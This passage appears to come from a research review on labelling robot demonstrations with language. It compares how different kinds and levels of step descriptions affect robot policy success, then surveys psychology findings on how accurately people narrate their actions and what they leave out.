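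Because the best kind of description varied, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, the *instructor*, to write a suitable one from the task and the first camera images. They trained the robot's policy on all four kinds of description so that it could use whichever one the instructor wrote. Success rose from 44% to 49% in both simulators. Picking the best kind for each task after seeing the results gave 51 to 52%, but this is probably slightly too high, because the best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck.

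A smaller test used one policy throughout and changed only the text it received.

| Text given to the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task instruction only | 44.3% |
| With physical motion | 46.1% |
| With a randomly chosen kind | 46.6% |
| With arm pose | 47.4% |
| With scene composition | 48.4% |
| With reasoning | 50.1% |
| With the instructor's description | 50.4% |
| With the best kind for each task | 52.4% |

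All four kinds of description worked better than the instruction alone, and so did a random choice among them. With only 340 trials, gaps of two or three points could be chance. But the ranking is almost the reverse of the one in the earlier kitchen results, where descriptions of reasoning helped much less than descriptions of physical motion. How much a description helps evidently depends on the policy's other training data as well as on what the description says.

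Longer text may help partly because it makes the policy use the words. Kim and colleagues examined which parts of the input influenced the policy while it closed the toaster oven door. The policy trained on short instructions attended mostly to the marker that opens the text and almost not at all to the words. The policy trained on motion descriptions attended to words such as "oven door" and "push". This is one example, but it fits the simple explanation that a short instruction adds little when the picture already makes the task obvious.

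### Three levels of description

In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim and colleagues vary the size of the step as well as the wording. They label each demonstration at three nested levels. For a task that involves moving fruit from a cabinet to a bowl, the levels are:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Composite (the whole task) | Open the cabinet, put the apple and banana in the bowl, close the cabinet |
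| Atomic (one subtask) | Transfer the apple into the bowl |
| Primitive (one movement) | Reach for the apple, grasp it, lift it, carry it over the bowl, lower it, release it, retract the arm |

Each segment also gets four styles of wording, from a terse command to a conversational request. The kitchen dataset RoboCasa 365 supplied the two upper levels. For the lowest level, a program cut 4,100 demonstrations into 27,113 primitives using only the movements of the arm and gripper. A closing gripper marks a grasp. Once the robot is holding something, mostly vertical motion counts as lifting or lowering, and mostly horizontal motion counts as carrying. The language model Opus 5 then wrote the descriptions.

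The researchers tested the policies on ten kitchen tasks with two to four subtasks each. In one condition, people wrote the sequence of instructions in advance, and the simulator signaled when to move to the next one. In the other, the AI model Fable 5 planned the sequence at the start, and another model decided from the camera images when each step was finished.

| Descriptions used in training | Success with prepared instructions | Success with Fable 5's plan |
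|---|---|---|
| Whole task only | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Subtask | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| Whole task and subtask | 41.7% | 40.2% |
| Subtask in varied wording | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| All three levels | 45.6% | 44.0% |
| All three levels in varied wording | 51.7% | 48.5% |

The whole-task policy received one fixed instruction, so its score is the same in both columns. The jump from 16.9% to about 40% mixes two effects, because the other policies trained on smaller steps and also had outside help choosing each next step during the test. The gains further down the table are better evidence about training, because those policies all had the same help. Every row averages two training runs of 240 trials each, and the policy trained on all three levels in varied wording did best in both runs.

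This is partly because the policies became better at following instructions. When told to "move the arm down", the policy trained only on subtasks did so in 11% of trials, and the one trained on three levels did so in 78%. Training on varied wording also made the policies less sensitive to phrasing. When Fable 5 reworded its own instructions, success fell by 4.2 percentage points for the policy trained on subtasks in one wording and by 0.9 points for the one trained on subtasks in varied wording.

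Small steps did not always help. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a harder set of household tasks, the policies almost never finished, so the researchers scored partial progress. Adding the three levels without varied wording gave no improvement over subtask labels alone. Adding both the levels and varied wording worked best, raising the progress score under Fable 5's plan from 0.084 to 0.143.

### Labels for 1.88 million demonstrations

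*PDRVLA* uses step labels at a much larger scale, covering about 1.88 million demonstrations (20,101 hours) in its training data. Its pipeline turned some of these labels into 1.1 million questions and answers about the current step, the next step and whether the current step is finished. Only about 17% of these examples come from datasets that had their own step labels. The vision-language model Qwen3.8-27B labeled the rest.

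The policy can write its own step description before acting, or act on the task instruction alone. On LIBERO-Plus, a large set of simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded in 90.23% of trials when it wrote the step first and 89.93% when it didn't. The difference is about 30 successes in 10,030 trials, which could easily be chance.

The difference was larger on eight longer kitchen tasks with 100 trials each. A policy trained without step descriptions succeeded in 26.25% of trials. One that described its step before every run of eight actions succeeded in 32.25%. Updating the description after every eighth run gave almost the same result, 32.13%. Updating it after every 32nd run lowered success to 20.63%, below the policy with no descriptions. At that rate, the step had changed by the next update more than half the time, so the robot was often following an outdated description.

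The same trained policy did much worse when the step descriptions were out of date, which is good evidence that it uses them. This also matches Sharma and colleagues' ablation, which showed that a correct description at the wrong time can do harm.

Another experiment in *PDRVLA* used longer text, which described the scene, the progress so far and the next movement. The pipeline wrote the description of the next movement by comparing the gripper's position with its position half a second later. Training on this text raised success on LIBERO's long tasks from 92.8% to 96.0% when the policy wrote no text during the test, and to 95.6% when it did. The text seems to have helped here by shaping what the network learned, since the policy didn't have to write it to benefit. Across all of LIBERO-Plus, though, the policies trained on the text did slightly worse than the one trained without it.

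### Useful labels and faithful labels

Results like these do not show that step labels divide the task where the demonstrator did, even when a policy learns better from them. If they showed this, researchers could infer the demonstrator's intentions from success rates, which are easier to measure.

Training on a text can improve a policy's performance even if the text doesn't capture the demonstrator's plan. The clearest example is DeMiAn's scene descriptions, which list the room and the objects in it. The prompt for them includes no request for an action or goal, yet training on them raised success at picking up objects by 13 percentage points.

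These experiments show that text can help for reasons unrelated to the demonstrator's plan. It can identify relevant objects, help the policy follow more kinds of instruction, or give the network something extra to learn from. The experiments don't show that several conflicting plans all work, because DeMiAn's four descriptions can all be true of the same segment. For example, a person can intend both to transfer an apple and to grasp it.

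Boundaries are a stricter test, because two different sets at the same level can't both be the ones the demonstrator had in mind. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* derives its primitives from a fixed rule, so they would be the same under all three of the tea-maker's possible plans. A policy trained on them would also improve by the same amount under all three, so we can't infer her plan from the improvement.

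In TACO's PIN task, more accurate step labels did not reliably produce more successful policies. The true steps were known because a program pressed the digits one after another. Policies trained on labels that were at least 90% correct never completed the task. Policies trained without the true boundaries did better than policies trained with them, so ranking by success rate alone would have put the true boundaries second.

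A policy's performance is still some evidence about its labels. Sharma and colleagues got their best result when they supplied the planner's true boundaries, and *PDRVLA*'s outdated descriptions made the robot worse. Labels have to match the movements consistently, or the policy can't learn what they mean. Poor performance is therefore a reason to suspect that the labels are wrong or badly timed. Good performance suggests that the labels fit the behavior, but it can't distinguish between the three decompositions of the tea recording, because they all fit.

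A test would need to put the robot in a situation where these decompositions lead to different actions, such as when the counter is already dry. A benchmark that only checks whether the kettle is full and switched on would miss the difference. Even the dry-counter test would show only what each set of labels had taught the robot, not which set was faithful. To learn that, someone would also have to watch the tea-maker when she hasn't spilled anything, or ask her what she does then.

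## How accurately people report what they are doing and why

Asking the tea-maker helps only if she can answer accurately. She could answer a question about her habits, such as "Do you wipe the counter when it's dry?", from a general idea of how people make tea, without remembering what she was thinking during the recording. An unprompted remark she made while reaching for the kettle is better evidence of her plan. How much better depends on what people can know about their own thinking, which psychologists have debated for decades.

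### What a speaker has available to report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) give the main defense of using such remarks as evidence. They treat speech as behavior to be explained, like eye movements or the moves in a puzzle, and do not assume that speakers describe their own minds correctly. They ask whether someone could have produced the same words without having the thought they describe.

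In their model, a person attends to only a few things at once, perhaps four familiar items, and holds them in short-term memory. The person can report these directly. Some also pass into long-term memory, where they are harder to find later and easier to confuse with similar memories. If the person never attended to something, they have no memory of it to report and will guess if asked.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of speech by how much work the speaker has to do.

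| Level | What the speaker does | Example from the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says aloud a thought that is already in words | "Two, three", while counting spoonfuls of tea |
| 2 | Puts a wordless thought, such as an image, into words | "The blue cup", while picturing it |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | "I'm wiping this because the kettle dripped" |

The model predicts that Level 1 speech leaves the task unchanged and that Level 2 speech may slow it down. Level 3 speech can change how the person does the task, because she has to think about things she would otherwise ignore.

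"Now the water" is probably Level 1 or 2, if the tea-maker had the water in mind as she spoke. Much of what researchers ask demonstrators to say is Level 3. This includes reasons, but Ericsson and Simon also include descriptions of movements the speaker doesn't normally attend to, such as which object she is moving where. She has to watch herself to describe these, so her description is much the same kind of evidence as an annotator's.

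As an action becomes automatic with practice, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so people can report less of what they do. An experienced tea-maker may have nothing to say about turning the tap but may still be aware that she is getting the water ready. If so, her words would be most useful for identifying the larger steps, which Land and colleagues could not find in gaze or movement.

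The form of a question matters too. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of learning that someone had a particular subgoal. Applied to the wiping, they would look like this:

- Someone asks, "Was a dry counter one of your goals?" and she says yes.
- Someone asks, "Did you have any goals along the way?" and she says that she wanted a dry counter.
- Nobody asks, and she says while working, "I want this dry before I switch it on."

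All three answers are evidence that she had the goal, each stronger than the last. She could say yes to the first question without remembering anything. The second requires her to name the goal herself, but it reveals that the questioner expects goals. The third doesn't give her that hint. The robot in Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues' study asked the first kind of question when it suggested grouping two actions into a task.

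### When people explain their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against trusting such reports. In one of its experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about position, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior with a plausible theory about what causes such behavior. An outsider can apply the same theory, and in their studies participants were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced their own behavior. If that were also true of steps in a task, the tea-maker's account of her wiping would be no more reliable than an annotator's.

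Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, found that people will explain choices they did not make, an effect known as *choice blindness*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. People noticed immediately in only 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% when later reports of suspicion were included. Some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

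Ericsson and Simon reply to Nisbett and Wilson that people give inaccurate reports when asked about information they never paid attention to. Someone comparing stockings is probably not thinking about which pair is on the right, so they have no memory of it to report. Ericsson and Simon also reexamine Maier's 1931 experiment, which critics of verbal reports often cite. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once, and Maier gave a hint by setting one of them swinging. Many who then solved the problem didn't mention the hint, but they said the solution had come to them in a single step. Everyone who described more than one step mentioned the hint.

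Another reply is that these experiments are about the causes of choices and preferences, whereas someone naming a step claims less. The tea-maker can know that she is about to fill a kettle without knowing why she prefers it to another. This reply works well for remarks made before the action, since she has no outcome yet to explain.

This defense is weaker for reasons given during a replay. Someone who watches herself wipe a counter and then says why is in much the same position as Johansson and colleagues' participants, who were shown a result and asked for reasons. She might sincerely say that she likes a clean counter, even if she had only been mopping up a spill. Some reasons are more reliable. The HD-EPIC participant who switched to the rough side of a sponge because a brush hadn't worked had probably noticed the problem at the time, because noticing it would have prompted the switch.

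### Speaking during the task and afterwards

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, compared reports given while solving a problem with reports given afterwards. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem: adding three-digit numbers mentally, solving anagrams, choosing the better of two gambles, and completing a pattern of shapes. Depending on the task, students worked in silence, thought aloud, or solved each problem silently and described their thoughts immediately afterwards. Students who reported afterwards were given one of three reminders. The table gives the average number of statements per problem for three of the tasks.

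| Task | Thinking aloud | Afterwards, seeing only her answer | Afterwards, seeing the problem | Afterwards, seeing the problem and a replay of her eye movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| Gambles | 9.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| Patterns | 17.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 15.0 |

Students reported much less when they had only their answers as a reminder, even though most problems took less than a minute. In the addition task, they failed to report 82% of the early intermediate results but only 30% of the final ones. Someone who describes making tea afterwards, without a recording, might similarly remember putting the kettle on but not the smaller aims along the way.

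The addition task also had the opposite problem. Students who saw the numbers a second time reported more than those who had thought aloud, including 5.2 early results per problem compared with 3.6. Russo and colleagues suspect that some of them redid the sum and reported the new calculation. It is also possible that the students who thought aloud left steps out. Counting statements can't show whether either happened, because nobody had an independent record of what the students were thinking.

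The replay of eye movements is the closest of the three to replay narration. It raised the number of statements to near or above that of the live reports, but part of the increase may be due to students being instructed to explain why they had looked where they did. A recording of the tea-maker has the same weakness as the sum. It can remind her of her plan, but it also shows her enough to work out a plan she never had.

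*The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding* (Spiers and Maguire, 2008) provides better evidence for replay. Twenty London taxi drivers drove customers around a realistic video-game version of the city. Immediately afterwards, they watched a recording of their driving and described what they remembered thinking, while an interviewer paused and rewound the video. They had not known this would happen, so they couldn't have prepared. The interviews took an average of 109 minutes for about half an hour of testing, and produced 12,484 separate thoughts.

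Nine of the drivers had eye-tracking data accurate enough to check their reports. When they said they had looked at something, the eye-movement record matched 94% of the time, to within about two seconds, even though many of the memories must have been more than an hour old. However, a driver watching the video could sometimes guess correctly that he had looked at a bus pulling out in front of him, and Spiers and Maguire don't say how often guesses alone would have been right. They also used the eye-tracking video to help time these reports. More importantly, the check covers only where the drivers looked, so a driver who correctly remembers looking at a side street could still be wrong about whether he was planning to turn into it.

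If the drivers' accounts are right, they also suggest that a plan can be looser than a list of steps. Drivers often planned only as far as a certain street and filled in the rest after turning onto it, and they replanned when they found a road blocked. They spent more time "coasting", with no directed thoughts, than in any other state. Their route plans mostly lacked the hierarchy of goals and subgoals that an earlier study had found in people walking through buildings.

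z may therefore not be complete when the recording starts. The tea-maker might decide on the water only once the cup is on the counter. A live remark at second 10 could show when she made that decision. By the time she watches the replay, she knows how everything turned out and may describe a series of decisions as a plan she had from the start.

Knowing the outcome is a particular problem when people explain their actions after a longer delay. In *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency* (Gamborg, Mehlsen and colleagues, 2023), seven newly qualified doctors thought aloud while treating older patients in a Danish emergency department. An average of 16 days later, they read a transcript of what had been said and explained their reasons. Some said things like "I should have done this" or "it is probably because I thought", which are judgments and guesses about what happened.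 Gamborg and colleagues conclude that the later explanations may have reflected the doctors' knowledge of correct procedure rather than what they thought at the time.

One doctor wrongly decided that a patient's hip was dislocated. In the later interview, he blamed the mistake on not looking at the side view of the X-ray. He can't have been thinking this when he made the decision, because he only learned about the side view when a supervisor corrected him. This explains his error well and would be useful to a teacher, but someone reconstructing his plan would have to leave it out.

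These doctors had only a transcript, and the researchers asked them for reasons, so the study doesn't show that replay narration with video would be wrong as often. The taxi drivers had video and spoke on the same day, and the interviewers asked them what they had been thinking, not why. Any of these differences could explain the difference in quality.

Later accounts can differ from live ones mainly for reasons other than forgetting. In *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, Whitehead, Taylor and Polman (2015) had six experienced golfers explain their thoughts aloud while playing six holes, then interviewed each golfer about two of the holes after ten minutes, two more after a day and the last two after two days. Only 41%, 38% and 40% of the topics, respectively, matched between the live and later accounts. If forgetting had been the main cause, the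 match should have worsened over the two days.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that the interviews asked about different things, such as which club the golfer had used and why. The golfers often mentioned practice swings and other preparations on the course, but rarely in the interviews. Some of the mismatch may also come from the analysis, because two researchers who classified the same sample of remarks agreed on only 71% of them. The mismatch is therefore poor evidence that either account was false, but it does show that a golfer's live and later accounts can lead to quite different lists of what mattered.

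An accurate recording of what people did can still leave their reasons uncertain. Yamada, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why the gaze behavior of expert physicians and novice medical students differ*, measured where doctors and students looked during a practice consultation, then showed them the recordings and asked about their thinking. Experienced doctors looked at the patient's eyes less often than students did, and said that too much eye contact could make a patient uncomfortable. The eye-tracking data confirm how often they looked, but the doctors could have looked less out of habit and still given this reason.

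Researchers who study problem-solving generally prefer live reports for these reasons. Zeng and Tao (2026), in *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, used them to compare 12 science teachers with 12 school students. Planning made up only 31 of the teachers' 739 classified thoughts and 22 of the students' 394. People who think aloud freely seem to talk mostly about what they are reading, trying and noticing, so a demonstrator who does this may name few steps.

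### Whether talking changes the task

Speaking during a task avoids the problems of memory but can change the performance, an effect known as *reactivity*. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who spoke while doing a task, usually a mental one, with people who worked in silence. According to Whitehead and colleagues' summary, asking people to say what they were thinking did not change how well they did, while asking them to explain their thoughts improved their performance. Ericsson and Simon had predicted roughly this result.

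If explaining their actions improves people's performance, it also changes how they do the task. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. In a follow-up experiment, people who gave their reasons silently improved just as much as those who spoke. The benefit evidently came from having to find a reason, and a cook asked to explain each step could be affected in the same way. She may describe her plan correctly, but she might have had a different plan, or hardly any, if nobody had asked.

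Plain thinking aloud has a better record. Ericsson compared people who solved a sliding-tile puzzle aloud with people who solved it silently, and found no difference in the subgoals they reached, such as completing the first row. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to learn about subgoals from speech. But the people who spoke made more moves on the first few puzzles, which suggests they planned less far ahead. The two groups entered their moves in different ways, though, so talking may not have caused this difference.

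Russo and colleagues found larger effects even when they asked students only to say their thoughts. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added numbers. It also slowed them by 44% on the anagrams and 22% on the gambles. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for lower accuracy in addition, because students had to remember partial results while they talked. It doesn't predict the change in accuracy on the gambles, where students were already thinking in words and numbers. The theory would also suggest more trouble with the patterns, which are hard to put into words, but the effect on accuracy there was too small to distinguish from chance.

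Only six students did each task under each condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The meta-analysis is better evidence of what usually happens. But an average can be near zero even when talking helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Russo and colleagues advise including a silent group for every new task.

Asking people to report after a task can also change how they do it. In some of Russo and colleagues' tasks, students who knew they would have to describe their thoughts afterwards also performed differently from the silent group. They may have worked more carefully or memorized a few things to say. Similarly, someone who records hundreds of demonstrations and narrates the replays may start doing the task in steps that are easy to name.

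Golf is closer to the physical work that robots learn. Whitehead and colleagues had 30 skilled golfers and 30 beginners attempt 30 putts each. A third of each group putted silently, a third said what they were thinking, and a third also explained their thoughts. The silent golfers made 6.6 putts on average, the ones who thought aloud made 9.5, and the ones who explained made 9.3. The differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that talking made the golfers putt worse.

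This result is limited evidence about narration during a task, because the researchers asked the golfers to talk only before and after the stroke, to avoid interfering with the movement. Someone steering a robot's gripper toward a peg has no such natural pause, and a demonstration may last several minutes. The putting study supports a rule like the one in Ego-Exo4D, where climbers and dancers spoke just before or after the action.

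The instructions also changed what the golfers talked about. Beginners mentioned technique, such as how to hold their arms, an average of 1.6 times when they only thought aloud and 8.9 times when they also had to explain. Skilled golfers mentioned it 4.4 times when only thinking aloud and 2.8 times when also explaining. If these remarks became training labels, only the beginners who explained would seem to divide a putt into many small technical steps, even though both instruction groups were trying to do the same thing.

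Describing a movement can also affect how well people remember it. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise*, Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean (2014) showed 92 adults short videos of fencing. After each video, half spent five minutes describing it in writing, and the others did an unrelated word puzzle. All then tried to pick out the same sequence from four similar ones.

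| Experience | Correct after the word puzzle | Correct after writing a description |
|---|---|---|
| Never fenced | 70% | 90% |
| Recreational fencers | 93% | 81% |
| Instructors and top athletes | 97% | 96% |

The drop among recreational fencers is an example of *verbal overshadowing*, in which describing something makes it harder to recognize later. Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues think it happens when people can see more than they can put into words. That would spare beginners, who don't yet see much detail, and experts, who have the vocabulary to describe what they see. A robot operator with a few weeks' practice might well be in the middle group, with the recreational fencers.

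Ericsson (2002) argues that such findings fit the earlier theory, because studies of thinking aloud encourage people to express their thoughts freely. The fencers had to write a description precise enough for a stranger to identify the video, which is much more demanding than saying "now the water". They were also remembering someone else's movements, which they never performed themselves. The finding is most relevant to a demonstrator who writes a detailed account and then marks the step boundaries from memory. If she can watch the recording as she marks them, she depends less on her memory.

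When the goal is to find steps, the most troubling kind of reactivity would be a change in how people divide an activity. Zacks and Tversky (1997), in *What's Happening?*, point out that activity is continuous, yet people talk about it as separate events, usually linked in a hierarchy. Zacks, Tversky and Iyer (2001), in *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events*, showed people videos of everyday activities and asked them to mark where one unit ended and the next began. Each person did this twice, once for large units and once for small ones, and some also described each unit as they marked it.

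A division is hierarchical in this sense if the boundaries of large units fall close to boundaries of small ones. In the tea recording, a viewer might end both a large unit and a small one at second 10, when the cup reaches the counter. If she ended the large unit at second 13, while the kettle was on its way to the sink, that boundary would fall in the middle of a small unit. People's divisions were hierarchical even when they didn't describe anything, but describing the units made the divisions more hierarchical.

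Putting the events into words may have helped the viewers notice structure that was already there, or it may have led them to adjust their boundaries so that the descriptions would make sense together. The study doesn't show which, because its comparison didn't include the true plans of the people in the videos. Since the participants were viewers, the result applies most directly to annotators and to people narrating a replay.

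A neat hierarchy in someone's narration is weak evidence that a hierarchy guided their movements. This matters for the dispute between Botvinick and Plaut on one side and Cooper and Shallice on the other, because people could describe a routine in terms of goals and subgoals even if it runs without separate goals and subgoals.

### From puzzles to manual tasks

Most of the evidence comes from tasks that people do in their heads, and Ericsson and Simon note that people who handle physical objects tend to say less about what they are doing. Some experimenters dealt with this by having participants tell them which moves to make instead of touching the puzzle themselves. Participants said much more, but the task was no longer quite the same, because they had to work out in advance moves that they would have tried by hand.

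When a person coaches a robot through a task with spoken commands, her commands are probably a good record of the steps she wants the robot to take. They are weaker evidence of how she would divide the task if she did it herself.

Another experiment in the same review resembles the procedure in *Yell At Your Robot*, in which operators named each skill before performing it. People solving a problem with switches needed fewer attempts when they had to say what they were going to do before they touched anything. If operators respond similarly, naming a step first may make them settle on a plan that they would otherwise have worked out as they went along. That could be good for training, because the words and movements would match more closely. But the narration would partly shape the plan, which might differ from the one the same operator follows in silence.

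Larger studies of speech are now practical. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people thinking aloud while they tried to combine four numbers to make 24. Software transcribed each recording and turned it into a map of the options the person had considered. The software and human coders agreed moderately. Arithmetic suits this method because people can put every operation into words and the task involves no manual work. A similar analysis of kitchen work would have to deal with long silences while people make movements they don't think to mention.

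None of these experiments involved people teaching a machine, and what people report may depend on who is listening. Someone talking to a robot might leave out purposes because she doubts it could use them, or use only step names she expects it to know. Saran and colleagues did study people teaching a robot, but they had no record of the teachers' plans to compare with what the teachers said.

Researchers could test both the accuracy of narration and its effect on performance by privately teaching operators different plans for the same job and having each of them do it with and without narration. Half might learn to gather the cup and kettle first, and the others to finish with the cup before touching the kettle. If listeners could tell from the words alone which plan an operator had learned, the narration would contain information about the plan. Comparing the narrated and silent recordings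 would show whether talking had changed the performance. But operators who have just memorized a plan can probably describe it better than people can describe a plan of their own, especially one they are still making up as they work.

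## What narrators leave out

Demonstrators mention only some of what they do, and one remark may cover a single movement while the next covers half the task. Even if every remark is true, a learner that treats them as a complete list of steps will merge some steps, miss others and mix large ones with small ones.

### Steps that experts no longer mention

The best measurements of what people leave out come from surgery, where trainees depend on experienced surgeons' explanations. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers as each performed a colonoscopy (an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera) in front of a trainee. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as they could.

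One of the researchers then went through the recordings and questioned each surgeon about the thinking behind the procedure. This structured interview is a form of *cognitive task analysis*, a group of methods for identifying the knowledge and decisions that a skill requires. The answers produced one list of 26 essential steps and one of 16 decisions (the paper also gives this number as 14, but its printed list has 16). The table shows the share of each list that the surgeons had covered while teaching.

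| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Even good teachers who were trying to be thorough left out about half the steps. But some of these gaps may not be real omissions. The lists describe colonoscopies in general, including removing polyps and choosing which kind of wire loop to use. A surgeon whose patient has no polyps has no reason to mention either step. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that a more difficult case might have led the surgeons to say more.

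Decisions were also missing when surgeons described an operation without performing it. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five used visual aids and surgical instruments, and one gave a structured interview. Those who relied on memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The interview produced a much more complete account, but only one surgeon was interviewed, so some of the difference may reflect that surgeon rather than the method.

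*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports separate figures for actions and decisions. Three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared transcripts of the teaching with a list of 46 steps.

| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average share left out |
|---|---|---|
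| Knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |

The experts explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

Of the things narrators leave out, decisions matter most to someone trying to recover a plan. The decision "wipe the counter if there is a spill" shows that wiping is a repair rather than a regular step in making tea. If tea-makers narrate like surgeons, they are more likely to mention the wiping than the condition for it.

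Sullivan and colleagues, like Ericsson and Simon, attribute such omissions to practice, and argue that experts have "literally lost access" to the steps. The cricothyrotomy results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The experts mentioned about 18 of the 46 steps while teaching and 20 when they described the operation in an interview, without a trainee, so being busy probably wasn't the main problem. Follow-up questions then raised the total to 31, so the experts can't have completely lost access to those 11 additional steps. They may have known these steps all along without thinking to say them, and they may also have worked some of them out when asked.

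### How researchers know what is missing

To count omissions, researchers need a complete list of steps. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe how a group at the University of Southern California made one for the cricothyrotomy:

1. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the goal, the equipment, the major steps, the actions and decisions, and the conditions for choosing each alternative.
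2. They turned each interview into a written procedure and sent it back to that surgeon for correction.
3. They merged the six corrected procedures into one "gold standard" document.
4. They sent the merged document to all six surgeons for further revision.

The 2014 study took place at the same university, and its six surgeons included the three teachers, so its list probably came from a similar process.

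A list like this is also based on what experts report, so it has the same weaknesses as the narration that researchers compare with it. If all six surgeons make a small movement without noticing, it won't appear on the list or count as an omission, which makes the omission percentages too low. The percentages could also be too high, because the merged list may include steps that only some of the surgeons take or think of as separate. For example, an expert who names 31 of the 46 steps may have forgotten the other 15, or may divide the operation into 31 steps.

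The percentages also depend on how finely the list divides the work. Campbell and colleagues' checklist for grading trainees has only 17 steps for the same operation, one of which is to make a vertical incision of 1.5 to 2.5 centimeters. A surgeon who says "now I cut down here" has covered that step, but on a longer list she might have missed several, such as finding the landmark or choosing the length of the cut.

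There is some evidence that such lists contain things trainees need. Campbell and colleagues taught 12 students and residents with materials based on the interviews and 14 with the usual ones. On a practice model, the first group averaged 17.75 out of 19 and the second 15.14. But the surgeons who graded them used a checklist made from the same interviews, so the test partly measured how well each group had learned the version of the procedure in the interviews. The result supports teaching from the list, but it can't show that any of the six surgeons had those steps in mind while operating.

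### Steps too obvious to mention

Narrators also leave out actions that require no expertise. In the EPIC-KITCHENS replay narrations, Damen and colleagues noticed that participants named "open" actions more often than the matching "close" actions. They suggest that by the time a door closes, the narrator's attention has moved to the next goal.

Another explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's *maxim of quantity*, which holds that speakers in a cooperative conversation give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who hears "open fridge" and then "take milk" can assume that the fridge gets closed, so the narrator doesn't need to mention it. Mentioning it might even suggest that something about the closing was unusual.

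If the cook didn't mention closing the door because her attention had moved on, the boundary between steps may come before the door shut, and her silence is a hint about where. If she was only being brief, her silence reflects what she thought her listener could guess. Researchers could test these explanations by telling half the narrators that their listener has never seen a kitchen. If those narrators mentioned far more closings, brevity would be the better explanation, although the instruction might also make them pay more attention to the doors. Even if attention explains the silence, it may have moved on earlier or later than it did during the cooking, because these participants were watching a recording.

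Researchers who extract facts from text call a similar problem *reporting bias*. How often people mention something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Writers seldom say that a banana is yellow or that a sheep is white. A program that counted colors in text could overestimate the number of black sheep, and one that counted verbs in kitchen narration could underestimate how often people close cupboards. Language models that write step descriptions learned from text with these gaps, so they may leave out the same steps, at least when their input doesn't clearly show the action.

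When a narrator leaves out a step, a robot can learn the wrong behavior. For example, a cook might say "get the milk", take it out, say "pour it", and then close the fridge with her free hand before pouring. If each label runs until the next remark, closing the fridge becomes part of "pour it". A robot trained on such recordings might look for a fridge door whenever someone asks it to pour. If she had closed the door before saying "pour it", the movement would have gone under "get the milk", where most people would probably put it.

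### Large and small steps in one narration

When people do mention a step, they can describe it at several levels. Someone at the sink may be making tea, filling a kettle and turning a tap at the same moment. *Action identification theory*, developed by the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner, concerns which of these descriptions a person has in mind. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*, a review that draws on the theory, gives two of its principles. People who can think of an action at either a higher or a lower level tend toward the higher one, which concerns its purpose. If they can't keep the action going while thinking of it that way, they tend to move to a lower level, which concerns how to do it. This suggests that narrators will describe easy, familiar actions broadly and difficult ones in detail.

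*The Emergence of Action* (Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues, 1984) tested a further consequence of the theory in two experiments. People sometimes find themselves doing something they didn't set out to do. The paper proposes that people can adopt a new understanding of their action and then continue it on those terms. The review reports evidence that people are more willing to adopt a purpose suggested by the situation if they have been thinking about an action's details than if they already have a purpose in mind. The new purpose can also change what they do afterwards.

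Struggling with the equipment could change a demonstrator's plan as well as what she says. An operator who is concentrating on the angle of a gripper may be more willing than usual to accept a goal suggested by an instruction or by a robot's question. If she then acts on it, the goal she later describes will be real, but she won't have had it at the start.

Evidence from earlier studies fits the theory only partly. In Whitehead and colleagues' study, beginners talked about technique more than skilled golfers did, but only when they had to explain their thoughts. In Saran and colleagues' study, teachers spoke less during errors. A hard stretch of a task may make someone think about details but leave her too little attention to talk about them, so it could produce either very detailed narration or none.

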